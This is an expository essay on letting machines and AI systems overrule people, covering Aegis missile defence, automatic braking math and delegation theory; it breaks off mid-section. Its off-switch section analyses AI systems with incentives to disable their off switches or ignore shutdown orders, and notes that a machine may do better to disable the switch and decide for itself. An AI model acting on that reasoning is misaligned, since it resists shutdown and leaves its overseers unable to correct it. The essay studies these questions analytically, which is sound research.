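# Giving AI systems authority to overrule people in military and other high-stakes settings, and when people accept it

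## What it means to let a machine overrule its operator

Some machines have the authority to act without their operators' agreement, or against what the operators are doing at the time. Software in fighter aircraft takes the controls to avoid hitting the ground, software in airliners limits how far a pilot can push the aircraft, and computers on warships can fire at incoming missiles. People give machines this authority mostly because they expect to be too slow or overloaded to decide well themselves. A *grant of authority* is a decision by people that a machine may act, within stated limits, without their consent at the time. Its *trigger* is the condition or event that brings the authority into force. The longest-serving of these machines follow fixed rules that engineers or crews wrote beforehand. People are now giving similar authority to AI systems, which get their behaviour from training,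 but much of the evidence on how people live with such grants still comes from the older machines.

A US Navy captain who expects a missile attack can take just seconds to give the ship's computer authority to fire on its own. The computer is part of the Aegis combat system, which connects the ship's radar to its weapons, and it follows rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a demonstration at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. In most settings, a sailor must act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, the computer fires at whatever matches the parameters in the rules, without needing anyone's approval. Scharre writes that it launched within "a handful of heartbeats" of the simulated threat, whereas a manual shot had taken well under a minute. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, thought manual fire was good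 enough against one or two missiles. He worried about several cruise missiles coming in from different angles while the watch of ten or twelve people was already directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats.

The captain hands control to the computer but keeps command after pressing the button. *Control* is the direction of how a particular task is carried out. Under Auto-Special, the Aegis computer directs the engagement by picking the target, working out the shot and firing. *Command* is the authority to set aims and give orders, with responsibility for the result. *The Officer at Work* (Swain and Pierce, 2017) defines it as authority that an officer holds "by virtue of rank or assignment". A machine that set aims for people and gave them orders would also have command, but the Aegis computer has none.

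Authority also differs from ability and responsibility. Ability is having the means to do a task, including the time. Authority is permission to do it, and responsibility is the duty to do it properly and answer for it afterwards. A sensible design gives no actor more authority than it is able to use, or more responsibility than its authority and ability allow it to meet. The missile attack makes that rule hard to follow because the computer has the ability to respond in the few seconds available, while the captain carries the responsibility with almost no ability to act.

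The Navy handles this by having the captain decide in advance. Officers and senior enlisted sailors start drafting the doctrine statements months before a deployment, the captain approves them, and the crew tests them on arrival with the weapons disabled. Scharre contrasts this with the Army's Patriot missile batteries in 2003, whose operators chose among a few modes that ran on rules other people had written years before. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) generalises the point in a five-level model in which human authority moves "upstream" into design and authorisation as machines gain autonomy. The model is a proposal, and the paper gives no measurements to support it.

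Burak Oktenli is less reassured. In a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he writes that when a system finishes acting before anyone can intervene, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". That seems too strong for Aegis, since the captain did decide on a rule. But the criticism is fair wherever the person who switches the machine on could not have foreseen what its rules would cover.

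### Advice, veto and no veto

A machine has the least authority when it only advises. A *decision support system* is software that recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person, who can ignore the recommendation by doing nothing.

Auto-Special goes further, because the missile launches unless the crew stops it. An officer keeps a hand on a key that cuts the firing circuit, and in the demonstration the crew also destroyed a missile after launch. The crew can therefore override the machine, which acts before they give an order but never overrides one.

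In the strict sense, a machine overrules a person when it prevails against what that person is actively doing. For example, the flight controls of some airliners, in their normal mode, stop pilots from putting the aircraft into a dangerous condition such as a stall, however hard they pull. An intervention is a *hard protection* if the operator cannot override it while it lasts, and a *soft protection* if the operator can override it with extra effort, such as by pushing harder on the controls.

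Speed is a good reason to let a machine act before anyone has agreed, but it does not justify letting the machine overrule a person who had time to object and did. To justify that, someone has to show that the person's judgement is likely to be worse than the machine's at that moment, for example because a pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

A veto can also exist only on paper. Oktenli points out that supervision becomes a formality when the machine acts faster than a human can review. Requiring approval doesn't automatically fix this. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a Lieber Institute article on drone warfare, argues that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is not exercising judgement, and calls the practice "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". How much time a person has, and what they can see in that time, matter at least as much as whether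 they must approve an action or can only stop it.

### The loop, and the scale of automation

Most public debate about these arrangements describes a person's place in a decision loop. The person is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for their approval, *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

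The US Department of Defense uses different terms in its policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that give people a way to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised. It also reports that the White House had ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, so the definitions may change.

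US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often say it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard. It also exempts some supervised weapons, including those that defend crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attack, from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The captain's case falls within that exemption.

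The loop terms describe an arrangement between people and a machine, and the same machine can be used in several arrangements. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre asks listeners to imagine that an Aegis ship is set to full Auto-Special and pointed at enemy territory, and then everybody gets off. The software is unchanged, but nobody is left to turn it off, and he considers the risk vastly different. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril as able to carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack.

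Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" in another sense, for operators who have lost track of what an automated process is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined experimentally whether intermediate levels of automation could keep people involved when they share a control task with a computer. An operator can therefore meet a regulation's requirement for a human in the loop without following what the system is doing. Partly for reasons like this, DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to drop the "loop" vocabulary and ask how, and how far, humans keep control over a process (*The End of the Loop*, 2026).

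*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, makes finer distinctions with a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does all the deciding. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then narrows them to one, which the person can accept or reject. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person in time for them to stop it. From level 7 up the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards; at level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. Auto-Special is near level 6 when there is time to turn the key and nearer level 7 when there isn't. The scale is less useful for hard protections because it ranks how much say a person has over the computer's choice and leaves out the pilot whose control inputs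 oppose that choice.

### Who or what picks the moment

The simplest trigger is a person switching the mode. Only the captain may activate Aegis doctrine, though the captain can delegate that power in advance, by written order, to the officer on watch. The advantage is that a person assesses the actual situation before making the switch. But that person has to recognize the need in time, and a surprise attack makes that harder.

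People can avoid this dependence by fixing a condition in advance. They choose a height, a closing speed or a time limit, and the machine acts when the reading crosses it. Aegis combines the two methods. The captain opens the period of automatic fire, and the system then selects each shot using the parameters in the doctrine statements.

The machine may also judge for itself when to take over. In the experimental cars of HAVEit, a European research project under way around 2011, the automation could take more control in an emergency or when the driver failed to respond to escalating alarms. The driver could always take back control, as the law required. Software has to infer from signs whether a driver is still fit to drive. The border between a fixed condition and a judgement is blurry, but roughly, a condition is fixed if a person with the rule and the sensor readings could say what the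 machine will do.

With AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, the answer is often no. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to such agents fails, notes that they work from vague instructions in ordinary language, which leaves them more discretion over how to do the task. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) tries to put bounds on that discretion with what it calls a delegation envelope. People approve rules instead of single actions. Inside the envelope the agent may act, at the edge it must ask, and outside it must refer the matter upwards or abstain. Since software often cannot be certain whether an action fits the rules, the paper adds a probabilistic version, in which an agent may take action *a* only if

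P(*a*) ≥ α(R(*a*)).

P(*a*) is the estimated probability that the action meets every condition of the grant, R(*a*) is a score for how serious the action is, and α is a threshold that stays the same or rises as seriousness increases. In an invented example, an agent might need to be 95% sure before restarting a server and 99.9% sure before deleting the server's data.

The formula does not account for the harm that waiting can do, which is the captain's whole reason for switching to automatic. Firing a missile is about as serious as an action gets, so a threshold based only on seriousness would hold fire longest on the ship where delay is most dangerous. Oktenli's own proposal has the same problem. He wants a machine to pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. That default suits a strike that can wait until tomorrow, but it would switch off the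 defence of a ship under mass attack.

### Scope, duration, revocation and return

People who grant a machine authority can therefore decide beforehand what it should do when nobody answers, along with the other terms of the grant. One of those terms is scope, which covers what the machine may act on and where. *Machines Under Command*, a commentary on autonomous weapons in The American Mind, points out that armies already grant human gunners authority of graded scope. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. The commentary argues that the same system extends naturally to machines. The permissions themselves do carry over, but "identified as hostile" means something different for a classifier than for a trained crew.

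A grant of authority can include a time limit, so that nobody has to remember to withdraw it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on digital identity for AI agents, gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses automatically. The Pentagon directive similarly requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders intended, or else end it or ask the operator for more input.

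*Revocation* means taking the authority back, either before the machine uses it or while it is doing so. A grant of authority should state who may revoke it and how. The directive calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate a system's functions. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University's research institute (INSS), recommends that the means of intervening be immediate, accessible and part of normal procedure. The Aegis key meets that standard well, because it works on the hardware and does not depend on the computer it restrains.

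Control then has to go back to someone, and the danger is that each side acts as if the other is in charge. The HAVEit cars gave up control only after detecting signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and some force on the wheel or a pedal. Without those signs, the car brought itself to a safe stop and stayed there.

### Stable delegation, acceptance and trust

A well-drafted grant of authority can still fail in use. In a *stable delegation*, people neither withdraw the machine's authority nor work around it when the machine uses it, and the machine stays within the limits of that authority. A crew ends the delegation if it quietly disables a protection after the third *false intervention* (an action by the machine when none was needed), even if the authority remains in the manual. A machine also ends the delegation if it acts outside its scope.

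Delegation between people depends in large part on accountability. Human operators know that what they do now can affect their own future, and *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that this knowledge makes delegation more stable before anything goes wrong. When an autonomous AI system acts, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it, outside the process that selected the action. If that is right, trust in the machine has to rest on design, testing and outside enforcement. Oktenli would put the check on permission outside the AI model, where an adversary who deceives the model cannot reach it.

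*Acceptance* means being willing to leave the machine's authority in force and live with its use. It differs from trust, which is the expectation that the machine will perform well. The Aegis crew turned the key back to safe as soon as each missile had launched, and Scharre concluded that they did not trust the automation at all, yet they kept Auto-Special ready for the day they would need it. Other people believe a machine is accurate but still think it should not decide whom to kill.

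Compliance, or going along with the machine on one occasion, does not necessarily mean that people accept its authority. A crew may comply out of habit, or because there was no time to do anything else, and then remove the system the next day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that people or machines carry out without scrutiny once they have accepted an authority. Counting how often people follow a machine in an experiment is not enough by itself to distinguish such habit from considered acceptance.

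Two common errors in relying on machines are *automation bias*, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a machine's output when it is better than the alternative. How often people override a machine isn't enough to show whether they are making either error, because the same rate may be sensible with one system and reckless with a better one.

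## Calculating when a machine should act without asking

Engineers who automate cockpits and control rooms have usually started from the principle that the human must have final authority. Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a set of guidelines for NASA, makes it the first rule of design that the human operator "must be in command". Billings reasons that US regulations hold the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. He adds that automation also fails, and that digital devices fail unpredictably. The crew then has to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep flying, so a faulty machine that can stop them from doing this is dangerous. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), on air traffic control, adds that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that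 operators will need their own experience and judgement for the rest.

Billings described automation that breaks this rule as "insubordinate". His example was an engine controller that cut an engine to idle if it ran too fast, even if the other engines had failed, and that pilots could not lock out. He preferred soft limits, which pilots can override, to hard ones. One crew had banked a wide-body airliner by 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several others had exceeded their aircraft's load limits in emergencies and nearly all recovered, though with damage. These cases show that an override can save an aircraft, but not how many other aircraft a hard limit would have saved. Billings allowed designers to take away the pilot's override if they had "truly compelling reasons". One way to judge whether a reason is compelling is to compare how often the person and the machine are wrong, and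 how much harm their mistakes do.

### When the person fails to act

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make that comparison for cars and conclude that the principle of final human authority holds in some situations and fails in others. They point out that the principle can be unfair to the operator as well as unsafe, since it makes little sense to blame someone who had almost no time to react just because they formally had all the authority. They also note that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If that meant the human must always be in control, a car could never brake by itself.

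In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. The computer checks whether the traffic is dangerous, and if so, whether the driver is braking. When it finds danger and no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Three probabilities decide how well this works:

- *d*, that the computer recognises a real danger
- *n*, that it recognises that the driver is not braking
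- *h*, that the driver heeds a warning and brakes in time

The chance of preventing the accident is then

warning: *d* × *n* × *h*

automatic braking: *d* × *n*

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two checks fail independently, so misreading the traffic doesn't make misreading the driver more likely. Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them.

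Automatic braking never does worse than a warning by this measure, because *h*, the share of drivers who heed a warning, is at most 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of cases of inaction, and that 70% of drivers heed a warning. Warnings then prevent 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7, or 66%, of the accidents, and automatic braking prevents 94%.

The computer also sometimes intervenes when nothing is wrong. If *f* is the probability that it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, it intervenes falsely in a fraction *f* × *n* of the safe encounters in which the driver is not braking. Suppose *f* is 1%, and one encounter in 10,000 is really dangerous. Over 10,000 encounters, the computer brakes correctly 0.94 times on average and falsely about 99 times, or about 105 false interventions for each correct one. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning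 Systems* similarly concludes that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will be true, even with a sensitive detector that has a low false-alarm rate.

Better monitoring of the driver would not improve this ratio, because *n* multiplies both correct and false interventions and so cancels out. To reach one false intervention per correct one, engineers would have to cut *f* from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

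Whether a ratio of 105 to 1 is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a rule for choosing between a person and a machine that weighs the misses and false alarms of each by how bad they are and by how often real failures happen. By the same reasoning, automatic braking is better than no help if a collision is more than 105 times as bad as a needless stop.

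Automatic braking is harder to justify when the alternative is a warning. Both make the same number of mistakes, and braking prevents only 0.28 more accidents per 10,000 encounters. A needless warning is annoying, but a needless stop can get the car hit from behind. Automatic braking is therefore the better choice only if a collision is at least 350 times as bad as the extra harm that a needless stop does over a needless warning. A fatal crash at motorway speed easily meets that threshold, but a scraped bumper in a car park probably doesn't.

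The share of people who heed warnings also changes with experience. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which operators learn to ignore a machine's advice after frequent false alarms. If *h* fell from 0.7 to 0.4, warnings would prevent 38% of the accidents in the example instead of 66%. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to cooperate in the moment, but a driver tired of needless stops can switch it off beforehand. Fighter aircraft that automatically steer away from the ground have the same problem, so their designers set limits on nuisance interventions.

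The computer can reduce *f* by waiting. Many situations that look dangerous three seconds ahead turn out to be harmless because the other car speeds up or turns off, and a computer that keeps watching can rule these out. But according to Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, drivers who get less time and distance are less likely to avoid the hazard. Suppose a driver takes a second and a half to notice a warning, understand it and brake. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the warning has to sound 30 metres before the point at which the car could start braking by itself. If the computer waits until that last point, it makes fewer mistakes, but a warning is then useless and the driver has no chance to veto the braking.

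### When the person is about to act wrongly

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, the driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer now checks the driver first, for instance by noticing more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. It can warn the driver, apply a soft protection by stiffening the steering wheel, or apply a hard protection by ignoring the driver's steering for a while. If *a* is the probability that the computer recognises the intended lane change, the chance of preventing the accident is

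warning: *a* × *d* × *b*₁

soft protection: *a* × *d* × *b*₂

hard protection: *a* × *d*

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the probabilities that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre after a warning and after feeling the wheel stiffen. The formulas again assume that the two checks fail independently. If *a* is 0.9, *d* is 0.95, *b*₁ is 0.7 and *b*₂ is 0.8, the three methods prevent about 60%, 68% and 86% of the accidents.

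So hard protection prevents the most accidents here too. All three methods are wrong equally often, interfering with a fraction *a* × *f* of safe lane changes, but the consequences differ. A false warning distracts the driver. With false soft protection, the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder, while false hard protection prevents the lane change. A driver who isn't trying to change lanes may not notice a false protection unless the car also sounds an alert, because drivers feel the stiffness only when they turn the wheel.

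These formulas leave out the driver's own judgement, which makes this case different from the first. Someone who fails to brake may not have looked, but someone who starts to change lanes has usually checked the mirror and is usually right. The better the operators are, the more often the machine is wrong when it disagrees with them. Suppose drivers misjudge one lane change in 1,000. With the earlier values of *d* and *f*, a hard protection then blocks between ten and eleven safe changes for each dangerous one. If drivers misjudge only one in 10,000, the figure returns to 105.

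Whether that matters depends on how much harm comes from wrongly blocking an action. A driver who can't change lanes may miss an exit, but a pilot who can't pull up hard enough may hit a mountain. Aviation Today (1999) contrasted Boeing's soft limits with Airbus's hard ones. Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, conceded that a load above 3.8 times gravity may damage an aircraft's structure, but wrote that hitting terrain damages it more severely.

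His argument works for a pilot who has correctly seen the mountain and can clear it by pulling harder, but not for one who is disoriented and pulls hard for no reason. A hard limit is better than a soft one only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than stopping operators who were right to push through. Inagaki and Sheridan recommend soft protection as a compromise, partly because drivers in simulator tests readily accepted automatic braking but were more reluctant to have a lane change blocked.

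### When it pays to let a person stop the machine

The same trade-off takes a different form when the machine already has the authority to act and must decide whether to let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyzed this decision mathematically for AI systems that can disable their own off switches. They were concerned that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the objective afterwards. They ran no experiments with real systems.

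The game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be, while the human knows. Both players receive the action's value if it goes ahead and zero if the robot is off.

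Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges perfectly, the good actions go ahead and the bad ones don't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In general, the advantage of waiting is

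Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where *U* is the value of the action, E is the average over what the robot believes about *U*, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets an action of that value proceed.

Real people make mistakes. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should clearly not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the general case for a person who is right with some probability *p*. In the example, waiting is worth

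0.6 × 10 × *p* − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4.

Deferring is worth more than 2, the value of acting at once, only if *p*, the person's chance of being right, is more than 0.6. It is worth 3 if the person is right 70% of the time and 1 if the person decides by tossing a coin. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being right whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. In such cases, a robot that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time.

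This changes when the stakes are unequal. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −34, so a robot that cannot ask anyone should switch itself off, which is worth zero. Asking a person is now worth 46*p* − 40, which is better than zero only if the person is right more than 87% of the time. So when an action could go disastrously wrong, requiring an unreliable person's approval can be worse than not acting at all.

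That result depends on the assumption that people are equally likely to err whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when the stakes are low and rarely when they are high, which makes a human veto more valuable for dangerous actions. Their assumption seems much more reasonable for someone with an afternoon to decide than for a crew with a few seconds.

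Wängberg and colleagues also consider a person who is better at recognising good actions than bad ones. If the person approves a fraction *g* of the good actions and stops a fraction *s* of the bad ones, waiting in the original example is worth 6*g* − 4(1 − *s*). Someone who approves everything has *g* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the result is 2, the same as the machine achieves alone. Someone who approves 95% of good actions and stops 10% of bad ones raises that to only 2.1. This calculation quantifies the complaint that drone operators who approve a machine's targets in seconds add almost nothing by doing so.

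The original paper has a formula for how much the machine's own uncertainty matters. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*).

π′ measures how steeply the person's approval rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is the gain from the person's knowledge, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot at random.

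An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but designers can also make a machine too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

### Delay, private information and wrong models

The game includes no penalty for asking. In the first example, deferring to a person who is right 70% of the time gains only 1 over acting at once, so acting is better if the delay would lose more than 1. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that AI agents can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. An emergency switch or a rollback may come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

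The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows, which is often false. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that even a perfectly rational person should sometimes have no say. In their example, an AI assistant has code to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code suits one version or the other, each with equal probability. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The value of running the code is:

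| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. A mistake with the older code loses only 1, while the newer code could crash the computer. So the best plan is to ask selectively, and not asking about the older code is no sign of bad intentions.

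Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone. In most military cases, each side knows something the other doesn't. A ship's computer has the exact radar track, while the captain may know that an airliner is due. Counterintuitively, the paper shows that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often.

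Two later models address when a machine should consult people over a series of decisions. In one, *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses at each step between acting and asking, and learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and act without asking when it is low. The original off-switch game is a special case with a single step, but the machine now defers because its rewards favour doing so, rather than because it is unsure what people want. This may be easier to build, but it relies on the designers getting the rewards right.

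*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI and a person who each have private information, with a penalty for both asking and checking. It shows how asking too often can backfire. If the AI asks only when something is wrong, the person can learn something from the fact that it asked. If it asks about good and bad proposals alike, a person who cannot tell them apart either approves them all, which makes asking pointless, or blocks them all, including the good ones. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, although the person here is entirely rational.

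A more basic objection is that the machine's willingness to defer depends on a correct model of people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines the approach behind the off-switch game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what people want by observing them. If a programming error, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, gives the machine a wrong picture of human values, the machine can ignore an instruction to shut down while following the theory perfectly. The paper treats such errors as realistic.

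*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that, for a machine that treats its objective as settled, a human override carries no information and is merely interference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted another gap themselves. If the machine can learn what people want from another source, it may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

These objections are serious for AI systems that infer their own aims, but less so for a braking computer with fixed rules, which cannot reason about its off switch. They are also a good reason for a hardware cut-off like the Aegis key.

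### Correlated errors, adversaries and disagreement about harm

The most serious problem with assuming independent errors is that the computer may miss the same dangers as the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas use *d*, the share of all dangers that the computer recognises, but the computer is needed only for the dangers that the driver misses. Fog can hide a car from both the driver and the sensor, which a test in clear weather would not reveal. If half of the dangers that drivers miss occur in fog, and the computer recognises 60% of those and 95% of the others, it recognises only about 78% of the dangers that drivers miss.

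Correlation between errors can also make false interventions more common. Suppose the computer falsely detects a lane change 5% of the time and falsely detects that the next lane is occupied 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, both happen together 0.05% of the time, which Inagaki and Sheridan regard as negligible. If a single fault causes both, they could coincide up to 1% of the time, or 20 times as often.

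In war, an enemy may try to cause these errors, but all of these calculations treat the false-danger rate as a fixed property of the machine and its surroundings. An enemy who learns what triggers a weapon can send matching decoys to make the ship waste its missiles, and will choose the moment when this does the most harm. A rate measured in peacetime exercises is a poor guide to the rate at that moment. An enemy may also exploit the off switch. In the game, a decision to switch the machine off always comes from the human and reflects what the human knows. If an enemy can imitate the operator's command, a machine that readily defers is easy to disable.

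Finally, each calculation requires people to agree on what counts as danger and how bad each outcome is. Inagaki and Sheridan concede that no single threshold suits all drivers, since they differ in skill and in how they see risk. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which correspond to no threat and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which meet the algorithm's criteria but seem unjustified to the driver. Better sensors can reduce false alarms but cannot do much about unnecessary ones, because the driver and the designer may agree on every fact and still disagree about how close is too close.

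The off-switch game avoids such disagreement by assuming one human with one set of preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) relaxes part of this assumption by allowing for people with limited rationality and for outcomes they cannot rank against each other. It also objects that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken person as trying to get the worst result. A captain weighing the ship's crew against the passengers of an aircraft that might be an airliner could well be unable to rank the outcomes, and the crew and the passengers would probably rank them differently. Someone has to decide how much each of those lives counts before an engineer can calculate whether the machine should fire without asking.

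## Binding oneself in advance, and the case of automatic nuclear retaliation

People who decide in advance when a machine should act sometimes change their minds when it does. A captain who approved a sound firing rule in harbour may want to turn the key back to safe when a missile is about to launch. Turning it back is right if the captain has since learned something the rule doesn't cover, but wrong if the captain is acting from the panic the rule was meant to guard against. People who foresee that panic can make the machine's authority hard to revoke, but this also makes its mistakes hard to correct.

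### Why people bind their later selves

The standard example of binding oneself in advance is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song but knew that it lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the story to define self-binding as doing one thing now to make it more likely that one will do another thing later. The binding has to work through something outside the person's mind, so a firm resolution does not count. Setting it up must also be easier than resisting the temptation would be later, as it was for Ulysses, who gave his orders before the singing began.

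Ulysses gave his crew authority over him that had a trigger and a time limit, and he could not revoke it in between. This was safe because he could learn nothing from the Sirens' song about how to steer. A captain may well learn something important in the middle of an attack, such as that an approaching aircraft is an airliner. Binding oneself in advance protects against a change of mood but does harm when the facts change, and a frightened person may not be able to tell which has happened.

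Elster's later book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), stresses that constitutions may really bind others, though people often describe them as societies binding themselves. The same is true of many machines. A captain who approves a rule and then stands watch under it is in Ulysses's position, but an air force that installs a hard protection binds its pilots, who may never have agreed to it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain influence over an opponent by giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees this has to expect a fight. Unlike Ulysses's ropes, this kind of commitment works only if the opponent sees it and believes it.

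Schelling later wrote about people who bind themselves against their own future wishes. In one of his examples, a woman asks her doctor before childbirth to withhold anaesthetic even if she begs for it. He treated which request the doctor should honour as an open question. An engineer who designs a hard protection decides that question in advance for everyone who will use the machine.

### Authority that can always be taken back

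To bind themselves, people must give a system authority that they can't revoke at will, but then they can't correct its errors. Economists have studied a version of this dilemma in firms, where a boss can delegate a decision and then reverse it.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best, and succeed with probabilities *E* and *e* respectively. The boss chooses the project if he succeeds and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate really decides in a fraction (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If a captain has time to assess only one target in five and the ship's computer always has a solution, the computer effectively decides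 80% of the time, although the captain could veto every shot.

Aghion and Tirole favor giving up the veto because people work harder on proposals that nobody can overturn. A computer with fixed rules doesn't need encouragement, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. The argument may still apply to the sailors who spend months drafting those rules and could lose interest if the captain never lets the computer use them.

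George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy go further in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They argue that inside an organisation only the top has formal authority, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Delegation then rests on a promise not to interfere, and the boss keeps the promise only while breaking it would cost more than it gains. In simplified form, the condition is

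*D* ≤ *V* / *r*,

where *D* is what the boss would gain by overruling the subordinate now, *V* is what the delegation is worth in each future period, and *r* is the interest rate per period. If *V* is 5 and *r* is 10%, the promise survives any temptation worth up to 50.

This kind of promise is weakest when a single decision matters most. It is also weaker with a machine than with a person, because a subordinate can stop making good proposals after a boss breaks a promise, while a computer works just as well the next day. Breaking a promise to a machine causes future losses only through its effect on people, for example if a crew that has switched a system off once gets used to doing so.

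Nuclear retaliation is the limiting case. Delegation may have no future value after a full-scale nuclear attack, so *V* is close to zero and a promise to let the machine proceed is barely binding. Anyone who wants the machine to keep its authority at that moment has to make that authority physically hard to revoke.

### What a difficult revocation procedure is worth

Designers can choose a middle option between a free veto and no veto by letting people revoke the system's authority but making that difficult to do. For example, they might require two officers to turn separate keys after each has given a reason.

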